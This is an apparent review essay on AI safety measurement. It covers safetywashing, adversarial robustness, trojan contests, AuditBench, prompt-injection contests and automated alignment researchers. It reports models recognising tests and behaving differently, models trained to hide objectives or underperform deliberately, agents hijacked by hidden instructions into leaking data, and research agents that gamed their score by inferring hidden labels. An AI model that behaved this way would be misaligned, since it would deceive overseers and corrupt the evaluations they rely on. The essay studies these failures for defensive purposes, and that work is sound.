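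Researchers have built verifiers that produce such proofs, but Zhou and colleagues point out that each method works only with a particular verifier. Ladner and colleagues call compulsory proofs a long-term goal for VNN-COMP. If the competition required them, d would rise to nearly 1 for every problem, and the penalty would then deter false proofs on problems that no other tool can solve.

A correct proof may still describe an idealised network that calculates with exact numbers. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) argues that existing neural network verifiers therefore can't rule out faults in the software that runs the network. It provides 912 problems written as C code in SV-COMP's format and tests eight software verifiers on them. This approach accounts for the rounding that happens on a computer, but its largest network has only 170,000 parameters.

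## When a safety score measures something else

Entrants in VNN-COMP know exactly which property they have to prove. Most safety benchmarks for language models target properties that are harder to define, such as honesty, fairness or resistance to misuse. Researchers score something they can observe, like answers to multiple-choice questions, and hope that it tracks the property they care about. The score can then rise while safety stays the same. The model may have become more capable, researchers may have optimised a convenient stand-in, or the model may recognise that it is being tested.

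### Safety scores that follow general capability

A language model that knows more and reasons better tends to do better on almost any written test. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examined how many safety benchmarks mostly measure this general capability. The title refers to presenting capability gains as safety gains.

They began with a table B of test scores, with a row for each of 26 chat models and a column for each of 12 capability benchmarks in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They rescaled every column to mean zero and variance one, so that no benchmark counted more because of its units. Then they looked for the weights w, one per benchmark, that spread the models' weighted totals as far apart as possible. Statisticians call this the first principal component. The capability scores of the models are

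c = B · w

This one number per model accounted for 70.8% of the variation in the table. Finally, the researchers ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 100% means the same order, and −100% means the reverse order. The researchers flipped safety scores where necessary so that higher always means safer.

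| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long texts (used in research on supervising advanced AI) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups alike in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
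| GCG | Resists computer-generated attacks on its safeguards | −28.4% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other. By that standard, QuALITY and ETHICS are capability tests. ETHICS tests whether a model can tell right from wrong, but a capable model can do that and still act wrongly. Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with capability.

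The choice of metric can be enough to cause the problem. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Researchers often measure this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the model's confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. If c is the confidence and a the share of answers that are right at that confidence, then

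Brier score = average of (a − c)² + average of a(1 − a)

Only the first term measures calibration. Suppose one model is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, and its Brier score is 0.24. Another model is always 99% confident but right 95% of the time. It is overconfident, yet it gets a better Brier score, 0.049, because it is right more often. In tests of language models, Ren and colleagues found that the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while a metric based on the first term alone had a correlation of only 20.1%.

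### When capability does make a system safer

Ren and colleagues want safety research to focus on properties that are measurably separate from general capability, and they want every new safety benchmark to report its correlation with capability. Developers will make their models more capable anyway, so problems that shrink as models improve need less help from safety researchers.

Improving a system's capabilities can still make people safer. A driverless car that sees better, for example, will hit fewer pedestrians. Ren and colleagues accept that more capable systems cause fewer accidents, but point out that people can also misuse them to do more harm. Their proposal works better as advice on where to spend research money than as a definition of safety, because anyone deciding whether to use a system cares about all its risks, including those that capability reduces.

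A correlation across models also doesn't show that a given safety method works only by raising capability. Researchers can test that by applying the method to one model and keeping everything else the same. Ren and colleagues reply that such controls rarely last. In earlier research on image models that cope with blurred or noisy pictures, for example, people proposed metrics that adjusted for capability, but later studies gradually stopped using them.

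Strong negative correlations also need careful interpretation. A weak model does well on WMDP because it knows little, so the score depends on capability almost as much as QuALITY does, but in the opposite direction. Ren and colleagues don't consider WMDP a risk for safetywashing because nobody can raise a score on it just by building a bigger model. But the ranking is still a poor measure of how well developers have protected a capable model.

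*Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (2026) shows how much capability alone can raise a safety score. It tested 18 open-source models that plan tasks for robots. Larger models produced safe plans more often, but this rate rose only 45% as fast as their ability to produce plans that work. The study explains the safety rate as roughly the product of planning ability and "safety intention", a measure of the model's awareness of danger. Safety intention stayed between 38% and 57% regardless of model size. If planning ability rises from 50% to 90% while safety intention stays at 50%, the rate of safe plans rises from 25% to 45%. This makes people near the robot safer, but even perfect planning would not raise the rate above 50%, so researchers also need to improve safety intention.

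Honesty is a similar case. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) measures a model's honesty separately from the accuracy of its beliefs. Larger models were more accurate but no more honest, and leading models often lied under pressure. A benchmark like TruthfulQA, which mostly rewards accuracy, would have shown the larger models improving.

### How the 2024 result has held up

The figures in *Safetywashing* come from only 26 models, all from 2024 or earlier. If two scores are unrelated, their correlation across n models will still typically be about 1/√(n−1) in size, which is 20% for 26 models. Chance can't explain a correlation of 82%, but it could explain Discrim-Eval's 33%. Chance correlations are more likely when many of the models are closely related. A correlation also doesn't show how steeply one score rises with another. In a comment under *The Bitter Lesson for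 AI Safety Research* (2024), a post by adamk, Ren and colleagues, the user nostalgebraist asked what *Safetywashing* meant by a benchmark's "slope", a term that doesn't appear in its methods section.

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily small samples can mislead. Across seven models, scores on two agent-safety benchmarks had a correlation of −64%, which suggested a trade-off, but across 18 models the correlation was 2%. The results also depended on the metric. In R-Judge, one of the two benchmarks, a model judges whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe. The main R-Judge score had a correlation of 76% with scores on a general knowledge test, but for the share of harmless records that a model recognised as harmless, the correlation was only 16%.

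R-Judge's main score has a worse problem. It is the F1 score, which combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its alarms that are right. If a share π of the records is unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" gets

F1 = 2π / (1 + π)

In R-Judge, 52.7% of the records are unsafe, so a program that labels every record unsafe gets an F1 score of 0.69. Five of 21 models scored lower, although all five could tell safe from unsafe records to some degree.

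The largest follow-up, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026), ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety. Capability benchmarks on the same subject mostly ranked the models in the same order, but safety benchmarks often didn't, and some pairs about bias or about refusing harmful requests had correlations near or below zero. Rankings on ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more strongly related to capability than to other rankings on the same subject. Format also mattered, as benchmarks that use a language model as the judge resembled each other more than benchmarks on the same subject did.

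BBQ, a popular bias benchmark, shows how this happens. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to identify who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model might choose John because it is biased or because it reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other bias benchmarks. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report for new commercial models.

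Weak agreement among the safety benchmarks doesn't prove that they are bad. Desai and colleagues point out that "bias" may cover several different things, in which case good tests of each would give different results. Either way, users can't treat a score from one test as a measure of bias in general.

A safety score's correlation with capability can also change direction. In 2024, sycophancy got worse with capability. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) compared larger and smaller versions of Google's Gemini. In generation 2.5 the larger model was more sycophantic (1.94 against 1.71, where lower is better), but in generation 3.0 it was slightly less so (1.46 against 1.53). The study couldn't confirm whether Google had changed its training. Newer models aren't reliably safer either. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) tested old and new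 models from nine product families on the same 40 scenarios. The rate of misaligned behaviour fell in five families and rose in four, including Grok (by 22.8 percentage points) and GPT (by 14.9). *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) notes early evidence from several benchmarks that more capable agents are easier to attack or misbehave more on their own. The 2024 percentages are therefore out of date, but the newer results strengthen the case for measuring the correlation instead of guessing it.

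### Tiny image changes as a stand-in for security

In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that changing a photo too slightly for people to notice can make an image classifier label it differently. Researchers turned this into a game with the same limit on changes as VNN-COMP's local robustness problems. The attacker alters a random test image, and a defence scores well if the classifier still labels it correctly.

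The game was convenient because a small enough change to an image leaves its original label correct, so nobody had to check the altered images. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) report in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that Goodfellow, Szegedy and a colleague had meant it as a toy problem and hoped that solutions would carry over to other problems. By 2018, well over fifty papers on defences had used these rules, and many included warnings about real attackers.

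Gilmer and colleagues examined the dangers that those papers named. The most common example was an attacker who makes tiny changes to a stop sign so that driverless cars ignore it. Such an attacker could cover the sign with a bag or knock it down, which takes no expertise and works every time. The researchers found no real product whose attackers would have to keep their changes invisible. The size limit is also a poor model of human sight. People don't notice when a whole picture shifts by one pixel, but the shift usually counts as a large change.

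They also described an attack in which the attacker submits ordinary, unaltered images until the program gets one wrong. Many defences made this attack easier by lowering accuracy on ordinary images. If a defence raises the error rate from 5% to 13%, the attacker needs about eight images on average instead of 20.

The best defence for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, shows how narrow the gains were. Nobody had beaten it under the standard rules, but when Gilmer and colleagues changed only the background, by more than the rules allowed, the defended program got every image wrong. When they drew random lines across the digits, they typically needed six tries to fool it. Even scores within the rules were unreliable, because testing a defence with a weak attack makes it look strong. Other researchers had already shown that 18 published defences were weaker than reported.

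Goodfellow co-wrote the paper but disagreed with part of it. Goodfellow thought security depends less on how many errors a program makes than on whether attackers can easily find them, repeat them and use them against other programs. Errors caused by tiny changes are often of this kind. Goodfellow also defended the research as basic science that might help security later.

The work did teach researchers to train programs on attacked images, build defences with mathematical guarantees and design much better attacks that adapt to a defence. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) also treats robustness as a useful measure of progress, independent of ordinary performance. *Safetywashing* supports this, reporting a correlation of −41.8% between image programs' accuracy and their resistance to a standard attack of this type. The benchmark therefore passes the test of being separate from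 capability, but it can still be a poor guide to security, which the correlation alone would not show.

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reviewed the field after it had moved on to language models, in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*. Nicholas Carlini, who broke many of the early defences, is a co-author. They write that even the toy problem remains largely unsolved after a decade, and that its replacements are harder to define, solve and measure. An attacker can now type anything, and there is no formal definition of a harmful answer, so researchers usually use another language model as the judge. A defence that filters answers much as the judge does could get a near-perfect score and still let through whatever the judge misses. A model that refuses every request also looks perfectly safe.

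Rando and colleagues discuss the view that researchers have simply moved from toy problems to the real one. They agree that showing an attack works on a real product is worthwhile, even if nobody can measure the harm exactly. For scientific progress, though, they recommend narrow problems with formal definitions, like the old image game. This is compatible with the 2018 criticism, because a narrow problem can show whether methods are improving, as long as nobody presents the result as proof that a product is secure.

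### Models that recognise a test

A language model can often detect that it is being tested on a benchmark. It might then behave better than it would in normal use, or it might behave worse because it infers that a simulated action has no consequences.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models can spot a test. They collected 413 transcripts from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked each model up to five questions about every transcript, such as whether the user seemed to have a real problem. They report AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so guessing gives 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of three companies did better than its predecessors. Joe Needham and colleagues (2025) had found scores of up to 0.83 overall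 and 0.95 for transcripts of agents at work. The two studies used different transcripts and questions, so comparing their scores doesn't show a trend.

A model with such a score can still make many mistakes in practice. Suppose it correctly classifies 80% of tests but also classifies 20% of real conversations as tests. If one conversation in a thousand is a test, only about 0.4% of the conversations it classifies as tests are tests. A model that behaved well whenever it classified a conversation as a test would also behave well in a fifth of its real conversations. The danger is greater if the model can identify some real conversations with near certainty, and an average like AUROC doesn't show whether it can.

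The measurements also depend on which questions are asked and which model wrote the transcripts. Questions that work well for one model can be almost useless for another, and using one fixed set lowered some scores by up to 0.08. Every judge rated conversations with Anthropic's Claude models as more realistic than others, and which model wrote the transcript explained 11.25% of the variation in the judgements. Li and colleagues partly correct for this, but they can't correct for a question that may itself suggest a test to the model, or for a model that hides what it has noticed. Their real conversations come from public collections and may not resemble what a company's users type.

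Other researchers examine a model's internal activity instead of asking it questions. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of six models, and in all of them it could separate test prompts from real ones with an AUROC above 0.7. This shows that the activity contains information about whether a prompt is a test, though the model may not use it.

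Evidence on behaviour is thinner, and some of it comes from reading models' written reasoning. Li and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being in an evaluation in up to a third of some test runs. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) adds that this model often identified the exact purpose of an alignment test. Anthropic reported that remarks about being tested rose from 20% to 80% while it trained Claude Sonnet 4.5. These figures are minimums, because a model can detect a test without mentioning it.

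Experiments that interfere with a model provide better evidence of cause. Li and colleagues list three from 2025 and 2026 in which researchers strengthened or removed the internal signals linked to recognising a test, and safety-related behaviour changed. Recognising a test can therefore affect a safety score, but how much it affects an ordinary score is still unclear, because changing these signals might also disturb other things in the model.

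The possible effect is easy to calculate. If a model recognises a share r of the test cases, and behaves safely at rate s₁ when it does and s₀ when it doesn't, its score is

S = r · s₁ + (1 − r) · s₀

With invented values of s₁ = 95% and s₀ = 75%, the score climbs from 79% to 91% if r rises from 20% to 80%, as those remarks did in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's behaviour outside recognised tests is unchanged. New test questions won't expose this if they look as artificial as the old ones, so it differs from the inflation caused by reusing a test. Li and colleagues want developers to publish a benchmark's detectability next to its safety results.

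### A review of 445 benchmarks

Such problems are common well beyond safety. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Twenty-nine experts recorded what each benchmark was supposed to measure, how it measured it and what its makers concluded, and nearly every paper had at least one weakness.

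About 78% of the papers defined what they wanted to measure, but almost half of those definitions were contested. The reviewers give "harmlessness" as one example, and alignment benchmarks often had contested definitions. Only 53% of the papers gave evidence that their benchmark was a valid measure, and 16% used error estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

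Bean and colleagues turn their findings into eight recommendations with a checklist:

1. Define what the benchmark measures, and score its parts separately.
2. Measure that and nothing else.
3. Choose questions that represent the whole task.
4. Explain the limits of any reused data.
5. Check whether models have seen the questions in training, and keep some hidden.
6. Use statistics to compare models.
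7. Study the mistakes that models make.
8. Justify why the score supports the conclusion.

The second recommendation applies directly to safetywashing. If a test of one ability also requires another, Bean and colleagues suggest testing the other ability separately and adjusting the score. For a bias benchmark like BBQ, researchers would first check whether the model can answer similar questions that involve no stereotype.

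Bean and colleagues use GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, as an example. They judge it a generally valid test of school mathematics, although models have probably seen some of the questions. Its makers also describe it as a way to probe reasoning, and Bean and colleagues want a clearer argument that it does this. A safety benchmark needs the same kind of argument to show that a model is safe to release because it refused, say, 400 test requests.

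The review has limitations. Most papers had only one expert reader, and when two experts read the same paper, they agreed only moderately. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, including many of those in current safety reports. None of its eight recommendations deals with a model that recognises it is being tested.

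## What alignment competitions have found so far

The organisers of an alignment contest need a way to recognise good answers before they can rank entrants. Some plant a flaw in a model and ask entrants to find it. Others ask entrants to demonstrate a failure, which the organisers can confirm by running the model. When neither is possible, judges read the entries and decide which ideas look promising. In 2026 researchers also had teams of AI agents work on alignment problems and scored their results automatically.

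### Trojans in image networks

A trojan is hidden behaviour that an attacker trains into a neural network. The network works normally until its input contains a trigger, such as a small pattern on a photo, and then gives an answer the attacker chose. For a 2022 contest described in *The Trojan Detection Challenge*, Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues (2023) trained thousands of small image networks. They made the trojans hard to spot by starting from clean networks and keeping the altered versions similar to the originals.

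In the main track, entrants received 3,000 networks, half of them trojaned, with labels for a third of the set. They had to identify the trojaned networks in the test set, and the organisers scored them by AUROC, on which guessing gives 50%. In other tracks, entrants had to predict which answer a trojan forces, locate its trigger, or build trojans that existing detectors miss. In a final round, entrants tried to detect trojans built with one of the best methods from the trojan-building track. The table gives all scores in percent.

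| Task | Measure | Best baseline | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect trojans | AUROC | 73.7 | 99.98 |
| Name the forced answer | Accuracy | 55.7 | 98.6 |
| Locate the trigger | Overlap with the true area | 6.6 | 28.4 |
| Hide trojans | Detectors' highest AUROC (lower is better) | 73.9 | 49.3 |
| Detect the hidden trojans | AUROC | 60.3 | 100 |

Open Philanthropy paid for the prizes. Across all tracks, 193 teams joined and 70 submitted something, but at most 18 teams took part in the detection task, according to *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* (2026), a report on a later trojan contest run by the European Space Agency.

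The hiding track's scoring was flawed because it rewarded entrants for pushing a detector's AUROC below 50%. Reversing such a detector's verdicts makes it useful, turning a score of 30% into 70%. The winners still beat the baseline after Mazeika and colleagues accounted for this. Other entrants then detected the trojans in the final round without any ranking errors, so evading current detectors is poor evidence that a trojan will evade future ones.

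The team that won the detection track trained a simple model on simple statistics of each layer's parameters. Mazeika and colleagues took this as good news for defenders, because it suggests that a trojan is hard to insert without leaving detectable traces. In *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024) found that a weighted sum of up to 1,000 informative parameters could separate clean networks from trojaned ones in most of the problems they tried. Their data came from the 2022 challenge and from TrojAI, a long-running US government programme with its own leaderboard.

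Trojaned networks in one TrojAI round had an unintended trace in their parameter sizes that is hard to explain. Huster and colleagues expected trojaned networks to have larger parameters because they must react strongly to a small trigger. In that round, the average sizes for trojaned and clean networks overlapped too much to be useful for detection, but a program that used the parameter sizes of each layer separately classified 64% of the networks correctly.

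These detectors are trained on models that the organisers made and labelled as clean or trojaned. An auditor who receives one unfamiliar model has no set of clean and trojaned models made in the same way. The near-perfect score may therefore partly reflect how easy the organisers' method of inserting trojans is to recognise. This is less of a problem for SoundnessBench, which plants counterexamples in neural networks to test verifiers, because a proof that a counterexample contradicts is wrong regardless of how the counterexample was planted.

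### A thousand triggers in one language model

The 2023 challenge moved to language models. The organisers trained 1,000 trojans into a single model, with ten triggers for each of 100 harmful output texts. Entrants saw the triggers for 20 of those texts and had to find triggers for the other 80. CodaLab's *Trojan Detection Challenge 2023* (2023) lists 188 participants and a $30,000 reward for the track with the smaller of two models.

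Each entrant's score was the average of two numbers between 0 and 1. The first, recall, measured how closely the entrant's triggers resembled the planted ones. The second measured how reliably those triggers made the model produce the harmful text. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) reports that the winning team scored 0.167 on recall and 0.987 on the second measure, for an average of 0.577. The best of three baseline methods averaged 0.086.

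About 95% of that improvement came from forcing. Recall hardly rose, and random sentences in the style of the known triggers would have scored 0.14 to 0.17 through chance overlaps in wording. The entrants had become very good at making the model produce the harmful text, but they had not recovered what the organisers had hidden. Many other strings had the same effect as the planted triggers. The organisers tried to fix this before the test phase but only partly succeeded.

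Readers who saw only the combined score would have concluded that "trojan detection" had improved sixfold. The contest did produce better methods of searching for inputs that make a model misbehave, which testers can use, but finding such inputs is different from detecting trojans. Maloyan and colleagues add that real defenders would usually lack the list of harmful outputs and the sample triggers. They also mention theoretical work suggesting that an attacker could plant undetectable trojans, so the organisers may have set an easier problem than a skilled attacker would.

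### Auditing a model with a secret

Trojans need a trigger, whereas alignment researchers also worry about models whose aims are wrong in general. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 exercise in which Anthropic trained a language model to exploit flaws in how it was graded and to conceal this objective. Four teams investigated the model without knowing what to look for, and three found the objective. In another 2025 game, auditors who could only converse with the models couldn't identify those that deliberately underperformed.

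Four teams are too few to estimate a success rate, and people who know the answer can't repeat the audit. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the human auditors with an AI agent and the single model with 56. Each was a version of Llama 3.3 with one of 14 secret habits, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or inventing citations about AI safety. They planted each habit in two ways, by training on sample conversations that display it or on invented documents that describe it. They also trained the models not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method.

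The agent questioned each model and made ten guesses about its habit. Another AI model counted the audit as a success if any guess was right. With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of its runs. The best extra tool, in which a helper model writes many varied text openings for the audited model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Tools that read the model's internal activity were less effective, and some did worse than conversation alone. One tool meant to make the model more honest cut success to 22.3% because the model reported faults it didn't have, which gave the agent false leads.

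The agent's success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the habit. Averaged over all tools, it succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models that had learned the habit from documents and had the weaker secrecy training, but in 22.2% on models that had learned it from conversations and had the stronger secrecy training. On the latter models, no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than about two points. The text-continuation tool reached 86.6% on the easiest group, probably because continuing a document resembles how those models learned their habit. The tools may also have done better on models with the weaker secrecy training because Sheshadri and colleagues had developed them on such models.

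AuditBench also found that a tool can turn up the right clue without helping the agent, a problem that a simpler test would have missed. In one case, the model being audited cheated on impossible coding problems by writing programs that stored the expected answers. A tool showed internal features about competitive programming, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and never tested for the cheating.

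### Do planted flaws resemble real ones?

If two ways of planting the same habit give such different results, there is little reason to assume that either matches a flaw that arises by accident in ordinary training. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that narrow training of this kind changes a small and readable part of a model. A natural flaw might therefore be more diffuse and harder to find, or it might be easier to find because nobody trained the model to hide it.

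The scoring can even work against the real goal. Llama has quirks of its own that the researchers did not remove. An auditor who found one would get no credit, even though it is the kind of unplanned flaw that matters in practice.

*The SaTML '24 CNN Interpretability Competition* (2024) describes a contest in which entrants used tools for explaining image networks to find 16 trojans. It says that real bugs need not look like trojans and that finding trojans is a basic sanity check, a modest claim that seems about right. A tool that misses known flaws should not reassure anyone about unknown ones. Finding the known flaws is a necessary test, but a tool's success rate on it shouldn't be quoted as the chance of catching a real problem.

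Contests with planted flaws would clearly have helped if a winning method later found an unplanted flaw in a model before its release, and sooner than ordinary testing did. None of the scores above measures this. The TrojAI programme's test team has run experiments that come closer. According to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), the team examined how overfitted the leaderboard's detectors were and how well they worked on "natural" trojans, which nobody inserted.

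### Failures that grow with the model

Organisers of a contest for demonstrated failures can check whether the model fails, so they don't need to plant a flaw. The Inverse Scaling Prize asked for tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. Larger models are usually better at almost everything, so exceptions could warn of problems that will grow as developers scale up. According to *Inverse Scaling* (2023), entrants submitted a set of questions with answers, an argument that the task mattered, and plots of how OpenAI's GPT-3 models of different sizes performed. The organisers offered up to ten prizes of $5,000, five of $20,000 and one of $100,000. Entrants in the first of two rounds received reviews and results on further models, and could improve their task for the second.

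The winning tasks showed that larger models can be more prone to undesirable behavior, such as imitating bad patterns in the text. However, *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) tested eleven of the prize tasks on even larger models and found that performance on six fell at first and then rose as model size increased. Adding a single worked example to the prompt made the trend on all eleven either U-shaped or flat.

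The original results still hold, since the models did get worse over the range the entrants tested. But those results apply to particular models and prompts, and the prize was meant to reveal a trend that continues. Six reversals out of eleven are a strong warning against extrapolating from a few model sizes. An advantage of this type of contest is that the tasks were public and the answers checkable, so other researchers could test the prediction within months.

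The idea of inverse scaling has outlasted some of the prize's individual results. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) built new tasks on which models do worse when they spend longer reasoning. The prize therefore helped at least by giving researchers a phenomenon to look for. It would have helped more if developers had used its tasks to prevent a failure from reaching users, but it is much harder to trace whether they did.

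### Public contests to break AI agents

Companies now let AI agents read email, browse the web and run programs. An attacker can hide instructions in something the agent reads, an attack researchers call indirect prompt injection. In 2025 the company Gray Swan held a public online contest that offered cash rewards for making agents break their rules. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes how the organisers fed successful entries into benchmarks and live leaderboards.

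A contest devoted to hidden instructions followed, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists six rounds of it between the end of 2025 and August 2026. Gray Swan built the contest with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and government AI institutes in Britain and the United States. The scenarios involve coding, using a computer and calling other software, and an attack succeeds if the agent does serious harm, such as leaking private data or sending money. Beam's developers used the contest to test their new model and joined other laboratories in sponsoring a three-week public contest with large prizes.

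The organisers of one contest kept 2,679 successful attacks across 41 kinds of harmful behaviour. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) explains that they took at most nine for each combination of model and behaviour, and that some combinations had none because nobody had succeeded. They published their testing software but withheld most of the attacks. Each participating laboratory received all the attacks on its own models, and the two government institutes received everything. This gave defenders many realistic failures that their own staff had not thought of.

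What such a contest shows about a model's safety depends on how many people tried. If each attempt succeeds with probability q, the chance that at least one of N independent attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − q)ᴺ

If each attempt has a one in 10,000 chance of finding a weakness, a tester who makes 100 attempts has a 1% chance of finding one, while a crowd that makes 10,000 has a 63% chance. A successful attack in a large contest is therefore unsurprising. The success rate is more informative, though it depends on the participants' skill and the size of the prize.

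Saved attacks also become less useful as a test over time. A developer can overfit a model to resist all 2,679 of them without making it much safer against the next one. A better sign of progress would be new participants with similar skill and rewards needing more attempts against each new generation of models. Frequent rounds allow this comparison, but only if every round includes the same scenarios and some older models. So far, the evidence that the contests find failures is stronger than the evidence that they have reduced them.

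Even when a contestant demonstrates a failure, a judge may need to decide whether it matters. OpenAI ran a contest in which people looked for unsafe behaviour in gpt-oss, a model anyone can download. *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded*, a blog post by a participant, ndurner, reports that jurors from leading laboratories assessed more than 600 submissions. One submission ndurner admired described a failure that also occurred in o4-mini, another OpenAI model. Repeating a failure on a second model is an easy way to tell a general weakness from an accident.

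### Prizes for ideas

Some alignment problems cannot yet be tested by running a model. In *Prizes for ELK proposals*, the Alignment Research Center asked how to train an AI system to answer simple questions honestly when it knows the answers. The center calls this problem "eliciting latent knowledge", or ELK. Suppose an AI guards a diamond in a vault and a thief tampers with the cameras. The AI may know that the diamond is gone and still report that it is safe, because people who saw the camera images during training would have rewarded that answer.

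A proposal to the Alignment Research Center had to work in the worst case, so one imaginable situation in which the trained system would lie was enough to rule it out. The center had been able to describe such a situation for every strategy it had thought of. In a first round, it evaluated 30 proposals from 25 people and paid $70,000 to eight of them. For the public contest in January and February 2022, *ELK prize results* reports 197 proposals, 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000.

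Some entries contained tricks or counterexamples that were new to the judges, but most explored approaches the center had already considered. The proposals were more similar than the judges had expected. Perhaps the problem has only a few natural approaches, which would be mildly reassuring about the center's own thinking. But the entrants had also learned about the problem from the center's report, and its examples and list of failed strategies may have led them to similar ideas. People who thought the worst-case standard was a mistake also had little reason to enter. We can't tell these explanations apart without a group that received only the problem.

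The center later said that a different open problem was central to its approach to ELK: how to reason when one assumes that unknown quantities are independent. So the contest did not solve the problem it set, though it may have recruited people to work on it. The center was happy to see so many people engage with the problem, and for a small field that could be the main benefit.

SafeBench, a competition run by the Center for AI Safety, offered three prizes of $50,000 and five of $20,000 for new benchmarks. It was open from March 2024 to February 2025, and the Center's *AI Safety Newsletter #53* reports nearly 100 submissions. The judges considered how clearly a benchmark assesses safety, how beneficial progress on it would be, and how easy it is to score. The last criterion probably favours problems that are already well understood, since a benchmark for a vague danger such as slowly growing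 deception would be harder to score.

The prize also rewarded work that would probably have existed without it. AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents under attack, won a first prize after its makers had presented it at a leading conference, according to Invariant Labs, which built it with ETH Zurich. Stanford Law School's *Tool Co-Created by Stanford Law Student Wins AI Safety Prize* describes how Cybench, another first-prize winner, came out of two established research centres at Stanford. The award may still have brought such benchmarks more users.

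One could measure the effect of a judged prize by comparing how many researchers, over the next few years, used entries that narrowly won and entries that narrowly lost. The organisers would have to keep the judges' scores, and ideally a second panel would score the same entries independently. If the panels disagreed, the prizes would depend as much on the judges as on the ideas. Neither organiser reported such a check in its announcement.

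### AI agents that do alignment research

In 2026, researchers at Anthropic let AI agents compete on alignment problems, with each agent trying to raise a score that the others could see. These were competitions only in a loose sense, because one group ran all the agents and the agents shared their findings.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, chose a miniature version of a central worry, that people will have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. A small model labels training data with many mistakes, and a larger model has to learn from those labels. The score is the share of the performance gap that the method recovers:

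PGR = (result − weak model's result) / (best possible result − weak model's result)

The best possible result is what the larger model achieves with correct labels. Suppose the weak model is right 60% of the time, the larger model would be right 80% of the time with correct labels, and a method gets it to 75%. The method has recovered 15 of the 20 percentage points, so its PGR is 0.75.

In a study by Wen and colleagues, two of the researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods and scored 0.23 on a task about which of two chatbot answers people prefer. Nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.97 in five days, using 800 hours of agent time and about $18,000. The 0.97 is probably too high because the agents could submit as often as they liked, which Wen and colleagues admit in effect turned the test set into practice material. But luck alone could hardly explain the whole gap between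 the two scores.

The agents also gamed the score in ways that none of the researchers had predicted:

- On mathematics problems, they noticed that the most common answer is usually right, so they could ignore the weak model's labels.
- On programming problems, they ran the code to see whether it worked.
- They trained many copies of a model from different random starting points and kept the luckiest.
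- They changed single answers, watched how the score moved, and so worked out the hidden labels.

Limiting submissions stopped this only when the limit was about ten over hundreds of hours of work. The Ladder, a leaderboard method that shows only clear improvements, would probably have blocked the last trick, but it would not have stopped the first two. Those two also passed a test on harder problems of the same type, because the shortcut worked there too.

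The methods transferred with mixed results. The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and programming, while another worked on mathematics but failed on programming. When the researchers tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the gain was half a point, within the noise. They suspect they had not drawn out the model's knowledge well enough. This result, though much less impressive than 0.97, is still the most important one for anyone who hopes to use these methods.

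A second study made the score harder to game. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents retrain small models to reduce ten known failures, including deception, flattery and leaking private information. The agents submitted their trained models without ever seeing the test questions. A separate program scored each model on three to five benchmarks and rejected it if its general abilities had clearly declined. The score was the geometric mean of the improvements, so a method that closed 60% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third got zero, while one that closed 30% on all three got 0.3.

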